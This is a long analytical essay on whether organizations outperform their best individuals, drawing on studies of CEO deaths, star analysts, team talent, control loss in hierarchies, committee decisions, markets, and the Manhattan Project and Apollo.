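Tootsie Roll, the confectionery company, rose in value by 7%, or about $140 million, when its head, Melvin Gordon, died in January 2015 (Gilroy 2016, *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance*). Investors apparently thought the company would be better off under someone else.

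Share prices show only what investors expect, and investors may exaggerate the importance of chief executives, but in this case their expectations seem to have had some basis. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability hardly changed after sudden deaths, because some companies did much better and others much worse. An earlier study of 109 deaths, by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, had found no unusual change in performance, and Jenter and colleagues think gains and losses canceled out there too.

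*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses chief executives' stays in hospital to study what happens when a firm is temporarily without its leader. Deaths can't separate the value of having a good chief executive from the value of having one at all, because a dead executive is replaced, whereas one in hospital usually comes back. The data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen taught. Profitability and investment fell while the chief executive was in hospital, but the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The results were strongest in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that rely on skilled staff.

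This is good evidence that small firms depend on one person's attention. It is weaker evidence that they depend on exceptional ability, because an ordinary chief executive may also be the only one who can sign a contract or settle a dispute. Judging by the share prices, large companies seem to depend less on their leaders.

Ordinary employees are hard to replace too. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, analyzed 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, firms became more likely to keep their remaining staff and paid them more, especially those in the same occupation as the person who had died. If new hires could easily have filled the gap, the firms would have had no reason to do this. Part of the damage after a star's death may therefore be the usual effect of losing someone who knows the job.

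### Stars who change employers

If stars' performance depended only on their own ability, they would do equally well wherever they worked. Groysberg and Nanda (2004) tested this in *Can They Take it With Them?* by studying securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Analysts suit the test because they appear to work fairly independently, and a star can move to another bank and do the same job.

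Using data from 1988 to 1996, they found that star analysts who changed employers immediately did worse, and that the decline lasted at least five years. The size of the decline depended on where they went and with whom:

| Type of move | Change in the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities, or without teammates | Largest decline |
| To a firm with equal capabilities | Decline for two years |
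| To a firm with stronger capabilities, or with teammates | No significant decline |

Top performers have usually been lucky as well as able, so some decline is likely even if they don't move. But luck alone would not explain why analysts who took their teams with them kept up their performance. Stars whose performance is already declining may get offers only from weaker firms, which might explain some of the pattern. Even so, the results suggest that much of what looked like individual talent came from colleagues and the firm.

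This makes the studies of deaths harder to interpret. A star who dies might have achieved much less in another group. So when the group does worse afterward, it has lost both the star's ability and a way of working together that took years to develop.

### Whether a team can have too much talent

Some psychologists have argued that teams with too many stars do worse than teams with fewer. Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014), in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, proposed that stars compete for status and that this harms coordination. They expected the problem in football and basketball but not in baseball, where players mostly do not depend on each other.

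The basketball analysis covered ten NBA seasons and counted a player as a top talent if he was in the best third of the league. The football analysis used the share of each national team's players who had contracts with the world's richest clubs. In both sports, the fitted curve for team performance rose with the share of top players and then fell, but in baseball it did not fall.

Swaab and colleagues fitted a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere even if the true relationship only flattens out. In their football estimates, the peak was at about 54% top players. The average team had 7%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so very few teams were near the peak.

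In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the basketball data. The parabola peaked at a 52% share of top players, and only 27 of the 297 observations lay beyond that point. They then fitted separate straight lines for teams with less talent and teams with more, and the line for the more talented teams was flat. In a larger set of 64 seasons, that line sloped upward. By that estimate, a talented team that raised its share of top players by ten percentage points would win about 2.5 more games in an 82-game season.

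*Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) found that extra talent did not harm teams in seven European football leagues over 42 seasons, and that its benefit did not diminish. Rich clubs can afford good coaches as well as good players, which may exaggerate the benefit. Still, the claim that too much talent harms sports teams now looks wrong. Too much talent could harm other kinds of teams, though. Swaab and colleagues cite a study in which a high proportion of high-status members harmed teams of financial researchers, who have no referee or scoreboard to settle who is right.

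### When the weakest member matters most

A team's results can depend as much on its weakest member as on its strongest. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product takes n steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If the worker at step i gets it right with probability qᵢ, the chance of success is

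q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

When a task succeeds only if every worker gets their part right, small differences in individual reliability become large differences between organizations. If errors are independent, ten workers who are each right 99% of the time succeed together about 90% of the time, but ten who are each right 95% of the time succeed only about 60% of the time.

Now suppose that nine workers are right 99% of the time and the tenth 80% of the time, so that the team succeeds 73% of the time. Making one of the nine perfect would raise this to only 74%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to 90%. A star therefore adds very little to such a team unless they take over the weakest member's step.

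The team succeeds only 60% of the time, less often than any member succeeds at a single step, but one person doing all ten steps at 95% reliability would do no better. The team can improve by having people check each other's work. If colleagues catch and correct nine mistakes in ten, each step becomes 99.5% reliable and the product succeeds 95% of the time. Structure can therefore make up for a lack of ability, provided that the mistakes are easy to recognize.

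Research is often the reverse of an O-ring process because one success is enough, so the strongest members matter most. An aircraft program involves both kinds of work. A few people must find a good design, and then thousands must carry it out without serious mistakes.

The model also explains why the most capable people tend to work together. Suppose a successful product is worth $100 million and a firm can replace a worker who is right 95% of the time with one who is right 99% of the time. If the other nine workers are right 99% of the time, the change is worth $3.7 million. If they are right only 80% of the time, it is worth about $0.5 million, because one of them will probably ruin the product anyway. The firm with the better workers can therefore outbid the other for the same person.

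### What AI companies pay for researchers

AI companies have bid very large sums for individual researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that the people who run AI companies, who have seen many researchers at work, do not think organization and computing power can replace the best researchers.

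Enormous salaries are weak evidence that organizations depend on star individuals. They don't require an enormous difference in ability, because the value of a person's ability also depends on what they work on. A researcher who makes $20 billion worth of computing 1% more productive is worth $200 million to the company, even if the next-best candidate would have made almost the same improvement a few months later. Companies may also pay high salaries to learn how a rival does things, or to keep the researcher from working for that rival.

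Bidding also favors the company that overestimates a researcher the most. Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to each of six companies, and the companies' independent estimates have a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest estimate will be about $75 million on average. Experienced bidders would allow for this, but companies that fear falling behind may not.

Organizations can also pay a lot for the wrong people. Boards chose and paid all the chief executives in the study by Jenter and colleagues, yet share prices rose when many of them died. If AI researchers are anything like Groysberg and Nanda's analysts, a company that hires one away from a strong team may be paying for performance that depended partly on the colleagues left behind.

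## Loss of control in hierarchies and the limits to firm size

A company that hires a brilliant leader still needs other people to carry out that leader's ideas. In a large organization, most of these people never meet the leader, so the ideas reach them through several layers of managers. Economists have studied how much is lost along the way, mainly to find out what stops firms from growing.

### Why the economy is not one large firm

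In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could buy whatever they need from each other. He answered that using a market has costs. People have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and a buyer often can't specify far in advance what a supplier should do. An employee instead agrees, in a single contract, to follow instructions within certain limits.

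Coase thought that although firms save these costs, one big firm does not produce everything because each additional activity is harder to organize, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. These problems are worse when the activities are varied, far apart or exposed to changing prices. A firm therefore tends to grow until doing one more thing internally costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm. New technology can move this point in either direction. The telephone, for example, made it cheaper both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier.

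Coase's argument implies that firm size has a limit but doesn't show what that limit is. Later economists tried to work it out from how instructions pass through a hierarchy.

### How control loss adds up

In the 1960s, Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, who both wrote books about bureaucracy, argued that leaders have less control over larger organizations. Williamson (1967) modeled this idea mathematically in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced the previous person's version of a story or drawing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 such copies.

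Williamson supposed that subordinates carry out a share α of what their superior intends. A firm with n layers has n − 1 steps between the top and the bottom, so if α is the same at each step, the share of the leader's intention that reaches the bottom is

αⁿ⁻¹.

The number of layers depends on the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to each manager. With a span of s, a firm with n layers has

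1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹ = (sⁿ − 1)/(s − 1)

people, of whom sⁿ⁻¹ are production workers in the bottom layer. The table assumes that α is 0.9 and that each manager has five subordinates. Its last column assumes that everyone costs $100,000 a year and that a worker who did exactly what the leader intended would produce $200,000 worth of goods.

| Layers | People | Intention that reaches the bottom | Useful work, in fully directed workers | Yearly profit |
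|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 81% | 20 | $1 million |
| 4 | 156 | 73% | 91 | $2.6 million |
| 5 | 781 | 66% | 410 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | 3,906 | 59% | 1,845 | −$22 million |
| 8 | 97,656 | 48% | 37,367 | −$2.3 billion |

Control loss alone does not limit firm size. Each new layer multiplies the number of production workers by five (s) and each worker's usefulness by 0.9 (α), so useful work still grows by a factor of 4.5. Adding layers increases output as long as αs is greater than 1.

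Williamson derived a limit to firm size by including staff costs. Each added layer multiplies the wage bill by about five but output by only 4.5, so wages eventually overtake revenue. In this example, the most profitable firm has five layers. Williamson also assumed that managers earn more than the people below them, which makes tall hierarchies even more expensive.

The most profitable size is extremely sensitive to α. If subordinates carry out 95% of what their superior intends instead of 90%, the most profitable firm has nine layers and 488,281 people, about 600 times as many as at 90%. The model explains why a limit might exist, but using it to predict that limit would require measuring α very precisely.

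The model also suggests how a large organization can be less intelligent than its leader. The firm with 97,656 people gets far more done than its leader could alone, but it carries out less than half of the leader's strategy. The leader's judgment may suffer too, because reports reach the leader through the same layers, and subordinates may leave out warnings. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who feared that the heads of large, authoritarian organizations would be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

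But in Williamson's model, anything the leader did not intend is worthless. A branch manager who ignores a foolish instruction, or adapts a sensible one to local conditions, also reduces the leader's control. If the leader is often wrong, some control loss may make the organization more intelligent.

### Whether the losses have to compound

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could prevent errors from building up, so firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true of a message that travels down a chain once, but a leader who visits a factory and sees that people have misunderstood an instruction can correct it on the spot.

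Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if everyone in it is honest and nothing outside it changes. In their simulation, a manager with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and then gives worse orders. Control collapsed in eight of the ten runs they show, each lasting 100 rounds of decisions. However, an earlier version produced no collapse. Control collapsed only after they assumed that answer quality falls more than proportionally with question quality. The simulation therefore shows that this vicious circle is possible, but not that it is inevitable.

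Other economists have explained control loss by a lack of effort. If workers know which 90% of the day their supervisor will watch them, they can idle for the other 10%. If supervisors can also idle when nobody is watching them, they supervise less, and the loss grows with each layer. But if the checks come at random, workers never know when it is safe to idle, so they have a reason to work all day. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) showed that with random checks, the number of layers does not limit the size of the firm.

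Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say a later paper refuted this result mathematically. Even if the result holds, it applies only to effort, and random checks can make people work hard at an instruction they have misunderstood.

In *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, Qian (1994) models a firm that chooses its wages, spans of control and number of layers. In the best arrangement, people nearer the top work harder and earn more. As the hierarchy grows, production workers put in less effort and earn less. But according to Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, profit in Qian's model keeps rising with firm size, though control loss makes it rise more and more slowly. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, realistic assumptions can produce either a maximum firm size or none, so theory alone cannot show that hierarchies have a limit.

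### Passing only the hard problems upwards

In Williamson's model, ideas start at the top and everyone else carries them out. Luis Garicano proposed a different kind of hierarchy in 2000, in which the people at the bottom deal with common problems and pass up only those they can't solve, so the experts above them spend their time on the rare and difficult ones.

Suppose everyone can handle ten problems a day, one problem in ten is hard, and only one person, the expert, can solve the hard ones. Working alone, the expert solves nine easy problems and one hard one each day. If the expert instead supervises ten others, they meet 100 problems a day, solve the 90 easy ones and pass on the ten hard ones. The expert then solves ten hard problems a day instead of one.

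Such a hierarchy never solves a problem that its expert couldn't solve, so it doesn't have greater depth than its best member. But it can apply the expert's knowledge much more widely. It also suffers less from control loss, because 90% of the problems never leave the bottom layer. The group has to recognize which problems are hard, and a worker who mistakes a hard problem for an easy one will not pass it on.

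Garicano and Hubbard's *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* looks for evidence of this in confidential census data on thousands of American law offices in 1992. Law offices suit this purpose because partners can leave routine work to junior lawyers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a review of the research by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, concludes that the evidence, though limited, has so far supported many of the theory's main predictions.

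Hierarchies can also save time. In 1993, Roy Radner analyzed them as networks of computers that combine large amounts of information. Suppose a firm wants to add up the sales figures in 1,000 reports, and reading a report takes one minute. One person would need 1,000 minutes. In a hierarchy, 100 clerks can total ten reports each, ten supervisors can add up ten of those totals each, and a manager can add up the last ten. This takes about 30 minutes. A million reports would need six layers and over 100,000 people, but would take only about an hour.

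This is an unusual case where adding people greatly reduces latency. It works because people can add numbers in any order and replace ten figures with their total without losing anything that matters. The same method would find the highest-rated of a million ideas. It would not help much with designing a strategy, because a detail in one report might matter only in combination with a detail in another, and people summarizing the reports would probably leave such details out.

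Delay also affects the best shape for a hierarchy. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a firm that tries to minimize the sum of its managers' wages and the cost of slow decisions. In this model, managers near the bottom should have more subordinates than those near the top, but the difference should shrink as speed becomes more important relative to wages.

### Committees and hierarchies

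Managers also decide which proposals to accept. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compared three ways for fallible people to make such decisions together. In a hierarchy, each level passes a project up only if it approves, so everyone has to say yes. In a "polyarchy", one person's approval is enough. A committee accepts a project if at least k of its n members approve. If each person independently approves a project with probability p, Condorcet's formula for a majority vote gives the chance that a committee accepts it, with the sum starting at k approvals instead of a majority. A hierarchy of n people accepts the project with probability pⁿ, and a polyarchy of n people with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

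Suppose a firm considers 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, and each person approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The last three columns show the firm's total gain for different values of the projects.

| Who decides | Good projects rejected | Bad projects accepted | Good +$1m, bad −$1m | Good +$10m, bad −$1m | Good +$1m, bad −$10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 20 | $60m | $780m | −$120m |
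| Hierarchy of three | 49 | 1 | $50m | $511m | $43m |
| Polyarchy of three | 1 | 49 | $50m | $943m | −$389m |
| Committee, two of three | 10 | 10 | $79m | $886m | −$14m |

When good and bad projects matter equally, the hierarchy does worse than any one of its members would alone, while the committee does better. The hierarchy is best if mistakes are disastrous, as they might be in running a nuclear power station. The polyarchy is best if a few successes can make up for many failures. So the same three people can be more or less intelligent than one of them, depending on how they combine their decisions and what is at stake.

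The hierarchy does need less work than the committee. The second person sees only the 100 projects that the first approved, and the third sees only 68, so the hierarchy makes 368 evaluations in total and the committee makes 600. These results assume that people make independent mistakes and tell each other only yes or no.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) suggests that hierarchies are particularly bad at choosing unfamiliar ideas, because each person is likely to reject even very good ones. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, but Xerox saw it. Two economics journals turned down Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial options, although one of them later accepted it. If there had been only one office-equipment company or one journal, either idea might have been abandoned. These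 examples are selective, however, because few people remember the bad ideas that a cautious hierarchy stopped.

### Firms with more than a million employees

If size had no disadvantages, industries should keep concentrating until a single global firm remained. *Diseconomies of Scale* points out that this is not happening. But control loss isn't the only possible explanation, since governments block some mergers and many owners don't want to sell.

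When Canbäck wrote *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* around the turn of the century, no American company had more than a million employees or more than ten layers of hierarchy. A million employees turned out not to be a limit, since Walmart now employs about two million people and Amazon more than a million.

With a span of five, a firm of about two million people would need ten layers. If α were 0.9, only 39% of the leader's intention would reach the bottom. With a span of 20, six layers would be enough, and 59% would get through. But managers with 20 subordinates have less time for each, so α might be lower.

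More importantly, α is probably much higher for some kinds of work than for others. A retailer can design one way of stocking shelves and use it in thousands of stores. Headquarters can send the instructions to everyone by computer, so very little has to pass by word of mouth through every layer. It can then compare each store's sales with those of similar stores. A research laboratory can't do this so easily, because its director may not know what a good result would look like until somebody finds one. The existence of huge retailers is therefore weak evidence that an equally large organization could carry out a subtle plan.

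A large firm can also withstand substantial control loss if it gains enough in other ways. Walmart's size lets it bargain for low prices and spread the cost of warehouses and software over many stores. Such a firm could be more profitable than its small competitors while making worse decisions.

Firms seem to have tried to reduce the number of layers. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf examined more than 300 large American companies and found that, from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, more managers reported directly to the chief executive and fewer layers separated the chief executive from division heads. Wulf later concluded that many leaders had removed layers to get more involved themselves, rather than to give the divisions more freedom.

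Better management can also raise the limit on firm size. Nicholas Bloom and other economists provided free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Productivity rose, and the firms that received help later opened more plants than the others. Before the experiment, the number of male relatives in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than its management quality did. Owners apparently expanded only as far as they had relatives they trusted to run a plant, which suggests that control was the main obstacle to these firms' growth.

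In principle a large firm could avoid the problem by buying small firms, leaving them alone and intervening only when it could improve on their decisions. It should then do at least as well as they did separately. Williamson argued in his later work that this fails because headquarters cannot credibly promise to intervene only when it helps, and because managers who no longer own their business have less reason to run it well. Similarly, a team could match its best member by deferring to that person, but often doesn't.

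### Prices instead of orders

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as an idle machine or a ship leaving half empty, and the people who have this knowledge could not put all of it into a report. But they can act on it themselves if they know the relevant prices. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

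A price can reach millions of people without passing through layers of managers, so it avoids most of the control loss in Williamson's model. Markets also resemble a polyarchy, because an inventor rejected by one investor can try another. Stiglitz argues in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design* that much of the advantage of a market economy comes from making decisions this way when people are fallible and information is scattered among them, rather than from the perfect competition of textbooks.

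The Soviet Union came closest to running an economy as one firm. Sah notes that Lenin had hoped to turn all of society into "a single office and a single factory". Outside observers thought the Soviet economy did remarkably well in some periods, but its long-run performance was disappointing. Sah argues that centralized systems are more volatile because so much depends on a few fallible people. If ten equally able planners each control a tenth of the economy and make independent mistakes, the expected result is the same as with one planner, but the standard deviation is about a third as large (1/√10). Sah's argument fits Jones and Olken's finding that the death of a leader affects growth mainly in autocracies. But the Soviet economy also suffered from weak incentives and political repression, so its failure can't be used to measure the effect of central planning alone.

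A market is probably better than any planner at matching millions of supplies to millions of demands, which requires enormous breadth and throughput. But a market has no goal of its own and can't choose one plan over another. Prices also leave out harm that nobody has to pay for, such as pollution. When Boeing designed the 777, it bought parts and labor on markets, but it relied on managers and engineers to decide how three million parts would fit together. Coase argued more generally that firms plan wherever planning costs less than using the market, so a competitive economy contains a great deal of planning.

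Investment returns are one way to compare a market with its most capable members. Most professional fund managers fail to beat a broad share index over long periods, so market prices seem to reflect more than the average expert knows. But a few investors have beaten the market by a wide margin for decades. One of the most successful, the Medallion fund, belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm with only a few hundred employees.

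## Wartime and state megaprojects

The Soviet economy is a discouraging example of central planning, but governments have planned some individual projects extremely well. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, are probably the strongest evidence that an organization can far exceed its most capable member.

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), an official history, puts the cost at about $2.2 billion. The project went from laboratory research to a finished weapon in two and a half years, between early 1943 and August 1945. Apollo took just over eight years, from President Kennedy's announcement in May 1961 to the first Moon landing in July 1969. It cost about $25 billion and involved some 400,000 workers,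 20,000 firms and 200 universities and colleges.

### Several routes to a bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make from the common kind of uranium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common kind and only slightly lighter, so separating the two is very hard. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four methods and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them at once. The table includes a fifth, which joined the project in 1944. Its costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and run to the end of 1945.

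| Method | Main difficulty | Contribution | Cost of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning uranium in a centrifuge | Vibration kept breaking the parts | None (dropped in November 1942) | None built |
| Deflecting uranium with magnets | Magnet coils shorted out | Final enrichment of the uranium | $478 million |
| Forcing uranium gas through a porous barrier | No usable barrier when construction began | Partly enriched uranium | $512 million |
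| Making plutonium in reactors | First large reactor shut itself down | All the plutonium for the bombs | $390 million |
| Thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using heat | Only slight enrichment | Slightly enriched uranium | $16 million |

The project had enough money to try several methods at once, so it didn't have to pick one when nobody knew which to choose. If four methods each have an independent 50% chance of working in time, trying all four instead of one raises the chance of success from 50% to 94%.

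In the end, the project combined its methods of enriching uranium. Philip Abelson had developed one of them, thermal diffusion, for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the project. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could be fed into the magnets. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 separating columns, compared with Abelson's 100. By the spring of 1945 the other plants were enriching uranium partway, and the magnets were enriching it the rest of the way.

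The project also overlapped steps that are normally done in sequence. Companies usually finish their research and run a small pilot plant before designing a full-sized one, but Groves's contractors designed production plants from unfinished research and mostly skipped the pilot stage. On December 1, 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. This haste caused many breakdowns, and the first four magnet units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. In Amdahl's law, serial steps are fixed, but an organization that can tolerate mistakes can start some of them early.

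The plant needed better designs as well as large scale. In 1940, a single laboratory instrument using magnets would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. Early plans for the plant called for 100 grams a day, which would have required almost a billion such instruments. The plans provided for about 2,000 units, so each had to work roughly 500,000 times as fast as the instrument. The plant at first fell well short of its target, but most of the gain still had to come from larger and better units rather than from their number.

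### What the project could not divide

For secrecy, the Manhattan Project divided its workforce so thoroughly that many people learned what they had been making only when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. But Oppenheimer wanted the scientists designing the bomb to be in one place, where they could talk freely.

The project depended on a few theorists. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer led a group at Berkeley that included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Felix Bloch and Robert Serber. They concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much uranium or plutonium as scientists had thought six months earlier. A year later, Los Alamos warned that it would need about three times the earlier estimates, and Groves doubled the size of the magnet plant in response. Tens of thousands of construction workers and operators relied on such calculations but could not have improved them. Brookings attributes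 less than 8% of the cost to Los Alamos and other research and development, though this leaves out much of the engineering that companies did.

The leading physicists were not always right. When the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in September 1944, it lost power after a few hours and then shut down. The reaction was producing xenon, which absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain it. DuPont's engineers had included many spare tubes for uranium, although some of the scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Adding uranium in these tubes allowed the reaction to overcome the xenon. The organization probably did better here than those scientists would have with the same money, because it included people with a different kind of experience.

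### The redesign of 1944

The simplest atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. If stray neutrons start the reaction too early, the pieces melt before they meet. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor was likely to contain plutonium-240, which releases such neutrons, and measurements of plutonium from a test reactor confirmed this in the summer of 1944. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on July 17, and the plutonium plant would have been useless without another design.

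The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing this idea, but William Parsons, who ran the weapons engineering division, had given it a low priority. Neddermeyer had trouble squeezing the metal evenly. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested compressing it much faster, which would also require less plutonium. Oppenheimer was excited by this and assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to perfect the technique.

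After the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory and focused most of its work on implosion, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. One division experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, another developed the explosives, and a committee kept the work on schedule. The laboratory approved a design in March 1945 and tested it successfully on July 16, one day short of a year after abandoning the gun.

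Few large organizations correct themselves so quickly. It helped that the measurements were hard to dispute, that Oppenheimer had the authority to move people, and that someone was already working on the alternative.

Implosion is also some evidence of strong synergy. Neddermeyer, von Neumann, Seaborg and Kistiakowsky each contributed something different, and probably none of them could have produced the bomb alone in the time available, whatever the budget. But the ideas came from individuals and small groups, and the project seems to have gained depth by combining a few people's insights rather than from the size of its 130,000-person workforce.

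Other countries' efforts help to distinguish the effects of intelligence from those of resources. British scientists made important theoretical contributions, but Britain could not afford a full program during the war. Germany, where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. Gosling attributes this partly to the government's failure to form a coherent strategy. The American project had money and priority over other users of scarce materials. When it could not get enough copper for its magnets, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. But without good theorists, the project might have used the same resources to build plants of the wrong size and a plutonium gun that did not work.

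### Making Apollo's parts fit together

Apollo needed less new science than the bomb did. Its main intellectual problem was making parts from thousands of firms work together, and NASA relied on systems engineering for this. Systems engineers specify what the complete system must do, divide it into smaller systems with their own requirements, then test the parts separately and together.

*Chariots for Apollo*, an official history, reports that NASA's headquarters office for human spaceflight had 400 people by February 1963. They and their contractors spent much of that year drafting a specification for the whole program. A small group specified what a much larger one would build, as Brooks later recommended for software.

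NASA's earlier projects had gone far over budget. The expected cost of Gemini, which preceded Apollo, rose from $531 million to $1.35 billion in two years. NASA therefore brought in Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile program. *The Program Management Concept* describes how he set up a central office with authority over everything from design to spare parts.

Twenty thousand firms form about 200 million pairs, so they could not all consult each other. Instead, NASA wrote documents describing the interfaces, the places where one part met another. *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, gives the example of the interface between the command module, which was Houston's responsibility, and the service structure at the launch site in Florida. The centers revised the document if a change affected performance, cost or schedule. Such documents also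 reduced control loss.

Simple interfaces made coordination much easier. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* explains that one person could fully understand the electrical connection between the rocket and the spacecraft and deal with the effects of a change on either side. It suggests that ten times as many wires might have required a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. A hundredfold increase is roughly what would be expected if any wire could affect any other, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of wires.

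Even with good interfaces, a small change in one part can cause trouble elsewhere. "Configuration control" means keeping an exact record of the design and allowing nobody to change it without permission. This will stop some good ideas as well as bad ones, but NASA presumed that any change was undesirable, because it invalidated earlier tests and might have effects that the first analysis missed. If an engineer wants to move a valve so that technicians can reach it more easily, others must first work out how the move would affect the wiring, the weight, the crew's procedures and the schedule. A panel or board then decides whether the benefit is worth the risk, and if it approves the change, everyone affected gets the new design.

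These methods did not prevent every serious mistake. In January 1967 three astronauts died during a ground test when a fire broke out in a cabin that contained pure oxygen and flammable materials.

### One engineer's campaign

NASA considered three main ways to reach the Moon. It could send a large spacecraft directly to the surface and back, which required an enormous rocket. It could use smaller rockets and assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit. Or it could use lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft stayed in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back.

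The third method saves a great deal of weight. A rocket that has to change its speed by Δv, with exhaust that leaves at speed vₑ, must start with

e^(Δv/vₑ)

times its final mass. Landing on the Moon and returning to orbit takes a total change of about 4 km per second, and the exhaust leaves at about 3 km per second. Each ton that makes the round trip therefore requires about 3.8 tons in lunar orbit. Leaving a ton of heat shield or fuel in orbit saves the other 2.8 tons.

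But two spacecraft would have to meet far from Earth, and nobody had yet done this even in Earth orbit. Clinton Brown, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, recalled in *Enchanted Rendezvous* that people were reluctant to believe it could be easy. His colleague Arthur Vogeley said they themselves "didn't think it was very complicated".

John Houbolt, another Langley engineer, did the most to promote lunar-orbit rendezvous, although colleagues had worked on it too. In May 1961 he bypassed several layers of managers and wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. The Space Review's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* describes the two-volume report that his committee issued in October. He wrote to Seamans again in November, "somewhat as a voice in the wilderness", and sent nine pages of criticism of the existing plans. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket development, endorsed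 lunar-orbit rendezvous in June 1962, and NASA chose it that summer.

The hierarchy did adopt its engineer's idea, but it took more than a year. It helped that other engineers could check Houbolt's calculations, that he had time to persist, and that a senior official would read his letters. If he had kept to the proper channels, the hierarchy might have adopted the idea later or not at all.

### How the two projects compare

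Both projects far exceeded any individual in breadth and throughput. No one person could have mastered reactor physics, plutonium chemistry, explosives and building huge factories, or designed every part of a Moon mission. The projects also had low latency for their size, partly because they could pay for work to proceed in parallel.

The evidence for greater depth is weaker. Implosion combined insights that probably no one person would have had, whereas the idea behind lunar-orbit rendezvous was well within one engineer's ability. Carrying it out took many people, but mainly because there was so much to design and test.

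### Less successful projects

People remember these projects because they succeeded. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Flyvbjerg reports in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget* that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Nine in ten of the largest projects go over budget, and overruns of up to 50% are common, according to the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*.

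The Manhattan Project would fail this test too. It cost over $2 billion, but the plan Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemized only $500 million. Missing a budget therefore doesn't prove an organization is unintelligent. Promoters may deliberately give low estimates to win approval, and a government that picks the cheapest-looking proposals will tend to pick those with the most optimistic estimates.

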